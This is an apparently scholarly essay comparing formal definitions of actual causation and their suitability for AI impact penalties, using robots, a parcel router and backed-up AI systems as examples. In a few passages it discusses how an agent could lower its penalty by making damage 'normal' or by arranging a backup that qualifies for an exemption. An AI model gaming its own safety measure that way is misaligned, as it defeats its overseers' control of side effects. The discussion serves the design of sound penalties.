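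Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, call this the problem of isomorphism, and they show that a case of preemption can also have the same equations as a case people judge differently. In their example, two bodyguards want to look as though they had foiled a poisoning. One adds the antidote ($B$), and the other adds poison ($P$) only once the antidote is in, so $P=B$. Without the antidote, there would have been no poison and the victim would still have lived. But if we hold the poison at its actual value of 1 and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the survival under all three definitions. Most people, though by no means all, disagree, because the antidote only removed a threat that it had brought about.

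For the robot, imagine that the waterworks notices the new filter and switches to a dirtier source, so that $K=F$. If $Q=\neg K$ means that the source stays clean, we get

$$Q=\neg F,\qquad W=F\vee Q.$$

The example of two AI systems that back each other up has the same equations as the robot example, $T=\neg A$ and $H=A\vee T$, if we take as given that the second system is at work. We wanted to count the first system's share of the work as part of its impact. A measure that uses only the equations must then also count the clean water as part of the robot's impact.

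### Hall's reductions

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007) that the standard accounts fail because they do not separate the *default state* of an object or system from deviations. A default state is roughly the value a variable takes when nothing disturbs it.

His own definition uses *reductions*. A reduction keeps all the equations but changes the context so that every variable has either its actual value or its default value. In effect, we delete some of the things that happened and add nothing new. $X=x$ is a cause of $Y=y$ if there is a reduction in which both still hold and $X=x$ is a but-for cause of $Y=y$.

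For the vase, let 0 be the default of every variable:

| Context | $R$ | $C$ | $RH$ | $CH$ | $V$ | Is it a reduction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| cat reset to its default | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| robot reset to its default | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

If we reset the cat to its default, the breakage depends on the robot's swing, so the robot is a cause. To show that the cat is a cause, we would have to reset the robot. But then the cat would hit the vase, which it didn't actually do and which isn't its default.

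The spare filter makes a difference only if contamination arrives ($K=1$). That is neither the actual value nor the default, so the robot is not a cause of the clean water. With the dirtier source, $K=1$ is the actual value, but a reduction leaves the equation $K=F$ in force, so contamination cannot occur without the filter and the robot is again not a cause. For the two AI systems, we can reset the second to $B=0$. The takeover $T=B\wedge\neg A$ then cannot start, so the first system's share of the work depends on the first system. Hall's account therefore separates two cases that all three Halpern–Pearl definitions treat alike.

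Hall's definition also gives a simpler answer about the polluted river. Under the 2005 definition, whether company B was a cause depended on what other amounts company A could have dumped. Hall's allows only two amounts for A, the 100 kg it did dump and a default of none. B's 60 kg makes no difference to the outcome in either case, so B is not a cause, whatever other options A had.

The verdict on the two AI systems is good only if the model includes a variable for whether the second system is at work. If the model contains only $T=\neg A$, there is nothing to reset. Hitchcock (2009), a reply also titled *Structural Equations and Causation*, answered Hall's criticism of the older accounts and offered six counterexamples to Hall's new account.

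The larger worry for an impact penalty is how much it depends on the choice of defaults. Suppose the cat leaps at everything within reach, and we therefore take $C=1$ as its default. We can then no longer reset the leap. In every reduction in which the arm swings, the vase would have broken without the swing, so the robot receives no penalty, just as under the but-for test.

### Ranking worlds by normality

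Halpern and Hitchcock keep the 2005 definition and restrict its contingencies. They define a *world* as an assignment of values to all the variables that have equations, whether or not those values obey the equations. An *extended causal model* consists of an ordinary causal model and a ranking of worlds, where $s\succeq s'$ means that $s$ is at least as normal as $s'$. The ranking has to be transitive, but it may leave two worlds incomparable, which is not the same as ranking them equal. Part (a) of AC2 then requires, in addition, that

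$$s_{X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w,\,u}\succeq s_u,$$

where $s_u$ is the actual world. In other words, the world we use as a witness must be at least as normal as what happened.

An earlier paper, *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010), illustrates the idea with a man who leaves work at 5:30, as he typically does, and gets home at 6:10 instead of 6:00 because of unusually bad traffic. People typically blame the traffic, not his failure to leave at 5:20. A world with ordinary traffic is more normal than what happened, but a world in which he leaves early is not.

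They offer "rough-and-ready guidelines" for building the ranking. If some variables have more typical values in world $s$ than in world $s'$, and none have less typical values, then $s$ is more normal. If each world has a more typical value than the other for some variable, the two are incomparable unless there is a special reason to rank them. They also assume that variables typically follow their equations.

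In the spare filter case, the actual world has $K=0$ and $F=1$, and the witness has $K=1$ and $F=0$. Suppose both variables are typically 0. The witness is more typical in its filter value but less typical in its contamination value, so the two worlds are incomparable and the witness doesn't qualify. The robot is therefore not a cause of the clean water, and the bodyguard is not a cause of the survival. Halpern adds that the same condition works for the 2015 definition, where it stops the antidote from being even part of a cause. In a 2008 version, he ranked every pair of worlds and so had to say that an unneeded antidote is more normal than poison without an antidote. Halpern and Hitchcock find it more natural to leave the two unranked.

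The cases of the conspiring bodyguards and the dirtier source require a further step. In the dirtier-source case, the actual world has $K=F=1$ and the witness has $K=1$, $F=0$. If each variable's value is judged separately, the witness is more normal than the actual world, which would make the robot a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock solve the bodyguards case by ranking the ways in which one variable can depend on another. Applied to the tank, this ranking makes it most typical for contamination never to come, less typical for it to come only if there is a filter, and least typical for it to come regardless. Contamination without a filter occurs only under the least typical arrangement, so the witness is ruled out.

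Ordinary preemption has a similar difficulty. To show that an assassin caused a death when a backup stood ready, we need a world in which neither of them acts, contrary to the backup's equation. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this world as normal because people don't usually poison drinks. They acknowledge that in both examples they depart from their own assumption that variables typically follow their equations. This freedom suits their purpose of representing the many ways people judge causes. The designer of a penalty has less freedom, because the normality ranking has to be fixed before anyone knows which verdicts it should produce.

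### Graded causation

An event typically has many causes, but people who ask what caused it usually want one answer. Halpern and Hitchcock explain the choice by comparing witnesses. A *best witness* for a cause is one such that no other witness for that cause is more normal. We should be more willing to call an event a cause the more normal its best witness is, compared with the best witnesses for rival causes. This makes causation *graded*, a matter of degree.

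Their evidence includes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser. In the experiment's story, a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Assistants and professors both take pens regularly, but only assistants are allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the problem 2.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant −1.2. Each act was a but-for cause, so the equations do not explain the difference. The normality ranking does, because a world in which the professor takes no pen is more normal than one in which the assistant takes none.

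Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller gap, 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. The assistant's rating rose by about a point, even though the assistant did the same thing in both versions. If a robot's penalty had the same property, it would depend on what other people were allowed to do.

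The law has a comparable rule about intervening acts. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it, the law counts her as a cause of the fire if he was careless but not if he was malicious. In the ranking, malice is less typical than negligence, which is less typical than carelessness. Anne's negligence therefore has a better witness than Bob's carelessness but a worse one than his malice. A robot that left petrol in a yard would get a lower grade as a cause of the fire if an arsonist lit the petrol than if a careless smoker did. That may be fair to the robot, but it weakens the penalty where leaving petrol about is most dangerous.

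Grading can also rank a cause lower the more remote it is from its effect. An impact penalty could use this, since almost any action has some remote consequences. In Halpern and Hitchcock's account of *Regina v. Faulkner*, a match set fire to a cask of rum, the ship burned, its insurer suffered a large loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The death depends on the match only because of several unusual conditions, namely the rum, other flammable material near it, the insurance policy and the executive's mental instability. The witness for the match as a cause of the death has to include all of these conditions. The witness for the insurer's loss has to include only the instability, so it is far more normal and the loss is the better cause.

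This result depends on the 2005 definition, which lets us assume there was no match, rum or policy when constructing the witness for the insurer's loss. The 2015 definition forbids this, so the only witness left is a world in which an insured ship burns and the insurer loses nothing. That world is less normal than what happened because it violates the equation for the loss. By the guidelines above, the insurer's loss is then not a cause of the death at all, while the match still is. A designer who prefers the 2015 definition for its other verdicts can't count on it to discount remote effects in this way.

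### Where an agent's defaults would come from

Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately leave open what counts as normal. Defaults can come from statistical frequency, moral rules, laws, an institution's policies, or the way a machine or an organ is supposed to work. Other writers use a system's starting state as the default, or the course it would follow if undisturbed. These two defaults correspond to the starting-state and inaction baselines of an impact penalty.

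The sources can conflict. Suppose a garden robot does not water the flowers ($W=0$) on a hot day ($H=1$), and they die ($D=1$), where $D=H\wedge\neg W$. Its makers built it to water flowers, and its owner told it to, but a weak battery has kept it idle on most hot days. The omission is a but-for cause of the death. The witness is the world in which the robot waters the flowers and they live, and it qualifies only if watering is at least as normal as not watering.

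| Source of the default | Normal value of $W$ | Did the omission cause the death? |
|---|---|---|
| how often the robot waters on hot days | 0 | no |
| the owner's instruction | 1 | yes |
| what the robot is for | 1 | yes |
| the robot's own inaction | 0 | no |

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a case with the same equation, in which a neighbour fails to water the flowers. Jonathan Livengood asked them what would follow if everyone knew the neighbour was unreliable, and whether people could then escape responsibility by building a reputation for negligence. They suspect that the neighbour would be no less culpable, but that people might see him as less of a cause.

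Livengood's question matters in practice when an agent learns what lowers its penalty. If normality is measured by frequency, a robot that breaks a vase every day makes breakage normal. A world in which its arm stays still is then less normal than what happened, so the swing does not count as a cause. The designer could prevent this by taking frequencies from other robots or from before this one arrived. But the frequently leaping cat would still be a problem, for the same reason as in Hall's account.

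Rules are harder to manipulate, since an agent doesn't change a rule by breaking it. But a rule can supply defaults only if we can tell whether someone broke it before we know what caused what. Halpern and Hitchcock note that the department's policy on pens meets this condition and that a rule such as "don't cause problems" would not. An instruction to avoid side effects doesn't meet it either, so it can't supply the defaults for a measure of side effects.

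Defining normality by proper function exempts too many of an agent's effects. If a robot exists to vacuum floors, a world in which it doesn't vacuum is less normal than one in which it does, so vacuuming can never count as a cause of scratches on the floor. One of the paper's referees raised the general worry that a typical event could not be a cause if its absence would be atypical. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the dependence still appears in the equations, and that actual causation is meant to be selective. This reply is little help for an impact penalty, because many side effects come from an agent doing its job as intended. The two AI systems would also be exempt. Working is normal for both, and so is taking over when the other stops, so every witness that would make either one a cause is abnormal.

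Inaction is the best default for the agent's own actions because it never excuses something the agent did. But it excuses every omission, including a failure to water flowers that then die and a driver's failure to act before a crash. It also requires a line between acting and not acting, and Halpern and Hitchcock doubt that we can always draw one. Their example is an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, which could be an act or merely the absence of breathing. A robot arm letting go of a vase is equally hard to classify.

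The designer still needs defaults for everything that isn't the agent's own action. Suppose these come from the starting state, and a robot in the sushi restaurant takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. To show that the robot caused the customer to go without a meal, we need the world in which it leaves the dish alone and the customer eats. That world is more normal with respect to the robot's action but less normal with respect to the meal, because the customer had not eaten at the start. The worlds are therefore incomparable, and the robot is not penalized for taking the dish. We could instead treat a meal as normal whenever nobody removes the dish, but then the defaults have to describe how the restaurant usually works, not just its state when the robot was switched on.

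### Doing without defaults

Huber (2013), in *Structural Equations and Beyond*, objects that a partly subjective notion of normality is hard to reconcile with the seemingly objective nature of actual causation. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the objectivity lies in the equations, which a companion paper, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), describes as "the objective core of causation". Once we have chosen the variables, the world determines the equations. A claim about what caused a particular outcome also involves a judgment about what is normal, which people have to defend with reasons.

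Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, reject defaults for a different reason. When two stories have the same equations but seem to need different verdicts, the equations may not be enough, but one of the models may also represent its story poorly. Fischer, in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, reports their claim that revising one of the models solves key instances of the problem. The coffee example favours their view, because the antidote stops being a cause once the model has a variable for whether any poison was neutralized. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves call this solution "arguably preferable" to their own.

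An older argument by David Lewis supports the same conclusion. He thought that when we single out one cause of a fire and dismiss the rest as conditions, we are only selecting among its causes. Hall wrote in 2004 that a complete list of a fire's causes must include the oxygen. On this view, the experiment with the pens is evidence about how people select causes. Halpern and Hitchcock agree that people select in this way, but they think selection is part of the concept of actual causation, because people ask for causes partly to find a good place to intervene.

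Researchers still disagree about whether a theory of causation needs a notion of normality. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, criticizes the case for adding normality rankings, while Gallow (2023), in *How to trace a causal process*, accepts that a theory of causation needs something like the distinction between default and deviant values. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes that distinction part of the causal model itself, alongside the variables and equations.

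The conspiring bodyguards are a harder test for Blanchard and Schaffer's approach than the coffee that nobody poisoned. If we add the same variable, $U=P\wedge B$, for poison being neutralized, the equations become $P=B$ and $S=\neg P\vee U$, and this time $U$ is actually 1. If we hold $P$ at 1 and remove the antidote, $U$ becomes 0 and the victim dies, so all three definitions still count the antidote as a cause. Someone who wants no defaults can try a different model or accept the verdict, since the antidote did neutralize real poison. But accepting it means counting the clean water as part of the robot's impact when the waterworks switches to a dirtier source.

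Even if Blanchard and Schaffer are right about causation, a penalty needs a default. The Halpern–Pearl definitions compare $X=x$ with any other value $x'$ the variable can take. A robot that stands still could have smashed every vase in the room, so standing still is a but-for cause of each vase being whole, and adding variables doesn't change that. The designer has to specify which alternative action to compare with, or which outcomes count as changes. Definitions of harm use a default action or a default level of utility for much the same purpose.

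## Definitions that also require production

Suppose a switch $S$ sends current through one of two circuits, and a light is on if either circuit carries current:

$$P_1=S,\qquad P_2=\neg S,\qquad Y=P_1\vee P_2.$$

The light is on whichever way the switch points. Philosophers use the word *switch* for any event that only selects the route to an inevitable effect. Lee and Bareinboim find it intuitively clear that such an event does not cause the effect, but under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition it does. With $S=1$, the second circuit is dead, so we may hold $P_2$ at 0. If we then set $S\leftarrow 0$, both circuits are dead and the light is off. The same witness works under the 2001 and 2005 definitions.

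An AI agent that routes parcels can send a heavy parcel to a house by the north road ($S=1$) or the south road ($S=0$), and the parcel cracks the doorstep either way. $P_1$ and $P_2$ mean that the parcel travels by the north and the south road, respectively, and $Y$ means that the step cracks. If the agent chooses the north road, a penalty based on any of the Halpern–Pearl definitions counts the crack against it, because the step would have stayed intact if the parcel had avoided the north road and still not taken the south road.

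Halpern has used normality to exclude witnesses of this kind, and a parcel that vanishes between two roads is abnormal. But the witness for the robot and the vase is abnormal too, because it requires a miss by a cat that never misses, as in Rosenberg and Glymour's objection. A rule that excludes one witness may well exclude the other. The definitions in this section are meant to separate the two cases by requiring production, meaning that the cause must bring about the effect through a chain of intermediate events.

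### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions for its effect, or NESS for short. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, writes this test in structural equations. Take conditions $X=x$ and $W=w$ that all actually held. $X=x$ *directly NESS-causes* $Y=y$ if, for some such $W$,

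$$f_Y(x,w,v)=y\ \text{ for every }v,\qquad f_Y(x',w,v)\neq y\ \text{ for some }x'\text{ and }v,$$

where $v$ stands for the values of the other inputs to the equation for $Y$. The first part means that $X=x$ and $W=w$ together guarantee $Y=y$, and the second that $W=w$ does not guarantee it alone. $X=x$ *NESS-causes* $Y=y$ if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from one to the other.

In the vase model, $RH=R$, $CH=C\wedge\neg RH$ and $V=RH\vee CH$. The swing ($R=1$) guarantees that the arm hits ($RH=1$), and the hit guarantees that the vase breaks ($V=1$), so $R=1$ NESS-causes $V=1$. The cat could affect the vase only through $CH$, which was 0. The arm's hit was enough to make $CH=0$, and $CH=0$ did not help break the vase, so the cat is not a cause.

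NESS and the 2015 definition are more similar than they appear. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity, and one of the twelve resulting definitions is equivalent to the 2015 definition. Wright's version also requires that each link in the chain operated in the actual case.

Beckers gives an example in which that matters, which fits the can of petrol that a robot left in a yard. An arsonist who would have used the petrol stays at home. His partner goes out only when he doesn't, and burns down the shed with fuel of his own. With $L$ for leaving the can, $I$ for the arsonist's coming, $J$ for the partner's and $D$ for the fire,

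$$J=\neg I,\qquad D=(L\wedge I)\vee J,\qquad L=1,\ I=0.$$

Under the 2005 definition, leaving the can is a cause of the fire. If we set $I\leftarrow 1$, the partner stays at home and the shed burns only if the can is there. The sufficiency condition doesn't rule this out, because the shed also burns when we don't set $I$. Under the 2015 definition, leaving the can is part of a cause, together with the arsonist's absence. Leaving the can isn't a NESS-cause, because the partner's arrival guaranteed the fire and the can added nothing to any guarantee that actually held. The 2005 revision was meant to handle cases in which nobody fires the gun, but it fails after this small change to the story.

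Unfortunately, the switch also counts as a cause under NESS. Setting $S=1$ guarantees that the parcel takes the north road, and a parcel on the north road guarantees that the step cracks. The other setting would have had the same result, but that is irrelevant to the test.

NESS has a worse problem as a measure of impact. Suppose the robot keeps its arm still and the cat breaks the vase. Keeping still guarantees that the arm does not hit the vase, the cat can reach the vase only if the arm does not hit it, and the cat then breaks it. So $R=0$ NESS-causes $V=1$. Beckers calls the same verdict about Suzy's not throwing "an unacceptable result". A penalty based on NESS therefore applies whether or not the robot swings, so it cannot influence the robot's choice.

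### Comparing the cause with its alternative

Beckers and Joost Vennekens had already proposed a definition that avoids this, though they did not connect it with Wright's work at the time. They require that the alternative should fail to do what the cause did. In NESS terms, $X=x$ is a cause of $Y=y$ if

1. $X=x$ NESS-causes $Y=y$ in $(M,u)$;
2. for some $x'\neq x$, $X=x'$ does not NESS-cause $Y=y$ in $(M[X\leftarrow x'],u)$.

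Under this definition, the router did not cause the cracked step. Choosing the south road would have guaranteed the cracked step too, so condition 2 fails. The robot that stands still while the cat breaks the vase is not a cause either, because swinging would also have broken the vase.

But the definition also excuses the robot that swings. Under $R\leftarrow 0$ the stillness NESS-causes the breakage through the cat, by the chain above, so condition 2 fails again. For a doomed vase, then, the definition is no better than the inaction baseline. It differs from the but-for test when the arm and the cat hit at the same instant. In that case $V=R\vee C$, and keeping the arm still would contribute nothing to the breakage, so the swing is a cause.

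Beckers attributes this version to a 2017 paper written with Vennekens. Their 2018 paper takes timing into account to deal with late preemption. Lee and Bareinboim date their entry for Beckers and Vennekens to 2018, but the conditions they evaluate don't include timing, so their verdict that the definition fails on preemption applies to the simpler version.

Beckers's own repair compares routes. $X=x$ NESS-causes $Y=y$ *along a path* $p$ if the chain runs through the variables on $p$. Under the *counterfactual NESS* definition, $X=x$ is a cause if

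1. $X=x$ NESS-causes $Y=y$ along some path $p$;
2. for some $x'\neq x$, $X=x'$ does not NESS-cause $Y=y$ in $(M[X\leftarrow x'],u)$ along any path made up only of variables on $p$.

The robot broke the vase along the path through $RH$. Had it stood still, the chain would have had to go through $CH$, which is not on that path, so the robot's swing counts as a cause again. But the router also counts as a cause again, because its north road runs through $P_1$ and the alternative runs through $P_2$. If a different route is enough to count as a difference, a switch always makes a difference, because all it does is change the route.

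Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reaches the same two verdicts by different reasoning. He argues that claims of actual causation are useful because they help us learn and communicate a causal model. If our model is the simplest one that fits the data, it may not allow for everything that could happen. We can loosen it by deleting an arrow from one variable to another and letting the second take any value that the deleted input could have given it. The deletion must leave no other path between the two variables, and the remaining inputs, at their actual values, must still fix the actual outcome. $X=x$ is then an actual cause of $Y=y$ if, in the original model or some model loosened in this way, changing $X$ might have changed $Y$.

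For the vase, we can delete the arrow from $CH$ to $V$:

$$V=1\ \text{ if }RH=1,\qquad V\in\{0,1\}\ \text{ if }RH=0.$$

The swing is a cause because the vase might have survived if the arm had not swung. The cat's leap is not a cause, because with every arrow in place the vase breaks whether or not the cat leaps, and the only other deletions the restrictions allow cut the cat off from the vase altogether. Lee and Bareinboim apply the definition to the switch by deleting the arrow from $P_2$ to $Y$. The light might then have been off if the switch had been in the other setting, so the switch is a cause.

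They count this as a misclassification. Beckers derives his definition from its purpose rather than from intuitions about examples, so the switch does not refute his main argument. He accepts, though, that a definition of actual causation has to give defensible verdicts. The designer of a penalty could likewise ask what the measure is for before deciding that the switch is a counterexample.

### Productive actual causation

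Lee and Bareinboim published their definition in May 2026 as a technical report of their laboratory at Columbia University. It has three conditions and a restriction on witnesses. A witness $W$ may contain only variables that would have kept their actual values if $X$ alone had changed to $x'$. We may set those variables to any values, including ones they never had. $X=x$ is then a cause of $Y=y$ if there are an $x'\neq x$ and a permitted witness $W\leftarrow w'$ such that:

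- C1, dependence: $(M[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w'],u)\models Y\neq y$, and no smaller part of this intervention can change $Y$, whatever values we give to the variables in $W$.
- C2, production: some path leads from $X$ to $Y$ on which every intermediate variable lies outside $W$, changes its value under the intervention, and is itself a cause of $Y=y$.
- C3, asymmetry: in $M[X\leftarrow x']$, the alternative $X=x'$ does not satisfy C1 and C2 for $Y=y$.

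Both $P_1$ and $P_2$ change when $S$ does, so neither may appear in the witness for the router, and the witness is empty. With $S\leftarrow 0$, the parcel takes the south road and the step still cracks, so C1 fails and the router is not a cause.

For the robot, $RH$ and $CH$ both change under $R\leftarrow 0$, but the cat's leap does not. We set $C\leftarrow 0$ as the witness:

| Intervention | $R$ | $C$ | $RH$ | $CH$ | $V$ |
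|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R\leftarrow 0$, $C\leftarrow 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $R\leftarrow 0$ only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C\leftarrow 0$ only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The vase survives only if we change both, so C1 holds. C2 holds because the path runs through $RH$, which changes from 1 to 0, and the same witness shows that $RH=1$ is a cause of the breakage. C3 holds because, in the world where the arm is still, its stillness didn't produce the breakage, since a swing would have broken the vase whatever we assume about the cat. The swing is therefore a cause.

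Setting $RH\leftarrow 0$ also gives a witness under which the breakage depends on the cat. But with $C\leftarrow 0$, the intermediate $CH$ stays at 0, its actual value. The supposed chain of production contains an event that did not happen and would not have happened in the witness either, so C2 fails.

The definition also gives the answer we wanted for the spare water filter that led the waterworks to choose a dirtier source. The filter caused the contamination that it then removed, so $K=F$ and $W=\neg K\vee F$. Contamination changes when the filter does, so it can't be a witness, and without a witness the water is clean either way. The robot that fitted the filter is therefore not a cause of the clean water, and we don't need a normality ranking to show this. But if there was never any threat of contamination, the filter does count as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim think a separate layer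 of normality judgments should handle that case.

As written, C2 mistakenly requires each intermediate to be a cause under the same witness as the original event. In the case of the robot whose single command $G$ moves two arms, either of which is enough to break the vase, the breakage depends on the command with an empty witness. But with an empty witness it doesn't depend on either arm, because the other arm still strikes, so the command fails C2 even though it is a but-for cause. In a firing-squad example with the same equations, Lee and Bareinboim give each rifleman his own witness and count the captain's order as a cause. Their algorithm also allows separate witnesses, so that is presumably what they mean.

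The can of petrol raises a more serious difficulty. Removing the can changes nothing about the arsonist or his partner, so we may set $I\leftarrow 1$. The shed survives if there is no can and the partner stays at home, but neither change alone would save it, so C1 holds. C2 holds trivially because $L$ appears directly in the equation for $D$, which leaves no intermediates to check. C3 holds because the absence of the can fails C1. Any setting that stops the fire with the can present must keep the partner at home, and that alone would have stopped it without the can. Lee and Bareinboim's definition therefore counts leaving a can that nobody touched as a cause of the fire. It correctly excludes the gun that nobody fired in the original example, but it gets this variation wrong, as the 2005 definition did. Every definition that requires NESS excludes both the gun and the can.

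Adding a variable $F=L\wedge I$ for whether the arsonist lights the robot's petrol solves the problem. The path from $L$ to the fire then runs through $F$, which is 0 both in the witness and in what actually happened, so C2 fails. The production condition applies only to steps that the modeller has included.

### Removing information instead of the cause

All the definitions so far ask at some point what would have happened with a different value of the cause, apart from plain NESS. Holger Andreas and Mario Günther have developed another approach. Andreas and Günther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, remove information about what happened until the effect is in doubt, and then check whether adding the cause settles it. Let $E$ be the list of values that the variables actually had. In their preliminary version, for variables with two values, $X=1$ is a cause of $Y=1$ if both events happened and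 some part $E'$ of the list satisfies two conditions:

1. the equations together with $E'$ leave open whether $Y=1$;
2. after the intervention $X\leftarrow 1$ they imply $Y=1$, and still do if we also impose any selection of the values in $E$.

For the vase, let $E'$ be empty. The equations alone don't imply that the vase breaks, since both the arm and the cat might have kept still. If we add the swing, the arm hits the vase and it breaks. If we add the cat's leap instead, the vase also breaks, because the cat hits it unless the arm does. But condition 2 lets us impose the actual value $CH=0$, and the leap then no longer implies that the vase breaks. So the swing is a cause and the leap is not. For the switch, the equations alone imply $Y=1$. The light remains certain however much information about events we remove, so the switch is not a cause.

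Andreas and Günther later added another condition to handle more complicated switches. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, counts seven definitions in seven of their papers. Under the latest, from 2025, we may remove only events that depart from a default or lie upstream or downstream of the cause. We have to remove the cat's leap to put the broken vase in doubt. If the cat leaps at everything and leaping is its default, we can't remove the leap, and the robot is excused, as it was under Hall's account.

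Beckers argues that this leaves Andreas and Günther with a dilemma. In some of their papers the equations alone distinguish a switch from early preemption, and in others the defaults do. If the equations make the distinction, their later definitions are wrong about several variants of the switch by their own standards. If the defaults make it, those definitions are wrong about early preemption whenever the backup is normal. This includes the case of two AI systems that back each other up, since both are normally at work. Beckers also proves that the 2025 definition is equivalent to one that tests whether the effect still follows when the cause is supposed absent. A suitably qualified but-for test would therefore give the same verdicts, although the 2025 definition doesn't mention one.

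### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the robot's swing counts as a cause in each of the two vase cases, and whether the setting of the switch does. Most people's intuitions are yes for the first vase case, no for the second, and yes for the switch.

| Definition | Vase, arm first | Switch | Vase, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| but-for test | no | no | no |
| Halpern–Pearl 2001 and 2005 | yes | yes | yes |
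| Halpern–Pearl 2015 | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| NESS | yes | yes | yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | no | no | yes |
| counterfactual NESS | yes | yes | yes |
| Beckers's nondeterministic definition | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and Bareinboim | yes | no | yes |
| Andreas and Günther 2022, preliminary version | yes | no | yes |

Lee and Bareinboim say that, as far as they know, theirs is the first definition within the standard framework of structural causal models to classify all of these cases correctly. The last row casts doubt on that. They set aside a 2024 theory by Andreas and Günther because, they say, it requires information beyond the model, but they do not cite the 2022 account, whose preliminary version uses only the equations and the actual values. Lee and Bareinboim's definition does have the advantage of covering variables with more than two values. In one of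 their examples, a selector has three positions, each of which turns on the same light through its own channel, and no position counts as a cause.

Getting three standard cases right is limited evidence for a definition. Modelling the can of petrol takes only one more equation than modelling the unfired gun, and that equation changes the verdict.

### Should an impact measure excuse switches?

Günther's *Disjunctive Antecedents for Causal Models* reports an argument for excusing them by the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. A train is heading for a person tied to the track. A man called Flipper sends it onto the left of two tracks, which join again before they reach the person. Sartorio thinks that the existence of another route is "sufficient to rob the event of the redirection of its causal powers". If she is right, penalizing the router for the cracked doorstep would penalize it for something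 it did not do.

The 2015 definition may also cause a practical problem, because almost every action selects a route for something. A robot that carries a cup around the left side of a table has chosen the cup's route to the kitchen, so it may be penalized for the cup's arrival and everything that follows from it. In a detailed world model, nearly every action would incur such penalties, which would obscure the penalties for real damage. If the penalty compares each action with inaction, it would also treat routes unequally. A router whose parcels take the south road by default would be penalized for parcels reaching the doorstep only when it chose the north road, so it would have a reason to keep the default even when the south road was worse.

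Even when the switch is excused, the router is still penalized for effects specific to the route it chose. If the north road runs past a flower bed and the van flattens it, the flattened bed has its own variable, which has an ordinary but-for dependence on the choice of road. The exemption covers only effects that both routes share. It also disappears if the router could have kept the parcel in the depot and the penalty uses that as the alternative, because the doorstep would then have stayed whole.

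The first objection to requiring production comes from the example of the two AI systems. If we take it as given that the second system is at work, then $T=\neg A$ and $H=A\vee T$, which are the equations of a switch with one circuit variable left out. Lee and Bareinboim accept that in early preemption generally, when the backup does not act because the first event occurred, the model has the structure of a switch and the first event is not counted as a cause. So each system could again do its share of the damage without it counting toward that system's measured impact. If we include a variable $B$ for whether the second system is at work, so that $T=B\wedge\neg A$, we can set $B\leftarrow 0$ as a witness, and the first system becomes a cause.

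The same step can make the router a cause of the cracked step, because if we add a variable for whether the south road was open, we may imagine that road closed. If we add a variable for the north road too, C3 rules the router out as a cause, because the two settings are now symmetrical. Lee and Bareinboim work through such a case, in which a control signal selects between two inputs that are both on. A designer who relies on their definition to count backed-up AI systems as causes, but not routers, must therefore decide which conditions to represent as variables in each case.

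Another way to deal with early preemption borrows the legal rule that a voluntary intervening act breaks the causal chain. The modeller declares certain variables to be *actors*, cuts the arrows leading into them, and holds them at their actual values. If the second system's takeover, $T$, is an actor's choice, we hold $T$ at 0, and the first system is a cause of the result. This works if we regard the second system as an agent that decides whether to step in. It is harder to justify for an automatic failover script, even though the damage and the incentive to arrange a backup would be the same.

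In Sartorio's example, a second man, Reconnecter, repaired the broken right-hand track in time for the train to have used it. Sartorio holds that neither man's act caused the death, and that the cause was the fact that at least one of them did what he did. Günther extends the language of structural models so that such an either-or fact can be a cause. But a penalty has to apply to an agent, so if Flipper and Reconnecter were robots, neither would be penalized for a death that would not have happened if both had done nothing.

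The 2005 definition makes each man's act a cause in Günther's model of the story, $D=F\vee R$. Lee and Bareinboim's definition does too, because neither act depends on the other and the equation is the same as for two simultaneous blows. Their exemption is therefore narrower than Sartorio's, which is an advantage in a safety measure.

Mistakenly exempting preemption is worse than penalizing switches. Penalizing switches makes an agent hesitate over harmless choices, which a designer can notice and partly correct by lowering the penalty's weight. Exempting preemption leaves real damage unpenalized and gives the agent a reason to build the backup that qualifies it for the exemption. Where the model cannot reliably distinguish the two, it is safer to penalize both, provided that penalties for switches do not become so common that they obscure everything else.

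## From a verdict of causation to a penalty

The definitions give verdicts on what has already happened, but an agent needs to know the size of its penalty before it acts. The simplest way to work it out is to go through the agent's forecast context by context, check in each whether the action would be a cause, and average the answers. As an illustration, let $a$ be the action under consideration, $a_0$ a default action such as standing still, and $w_i$ the weight that the designer gives to variable $V_i$. The penalty is then

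$$I(a)=\sum_i w_i\sum_u \Pr(u)\,c_i(a,u),$$

where $c_i(a,u)$ is 1 if, in context $u$, doing $a$ rather than $a_0$ is an actual cause (or part of one) of the value that $V_i$ takes, and 0 otherwise. For each variable, the agent pays the weight times the probability that its action is an actual cause of that variable's value. The formula names a default action because standing still would otherwise count as a cause of every vase in the room being whole.

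### The vase with numbers

In this example, the vase has a weight of 1, every other variable has a weight of 0, and the cat leaps with probability 0.9, as before. A *dependence penalty* uses the same formula but replaces the test for actual causation with the but-for test.

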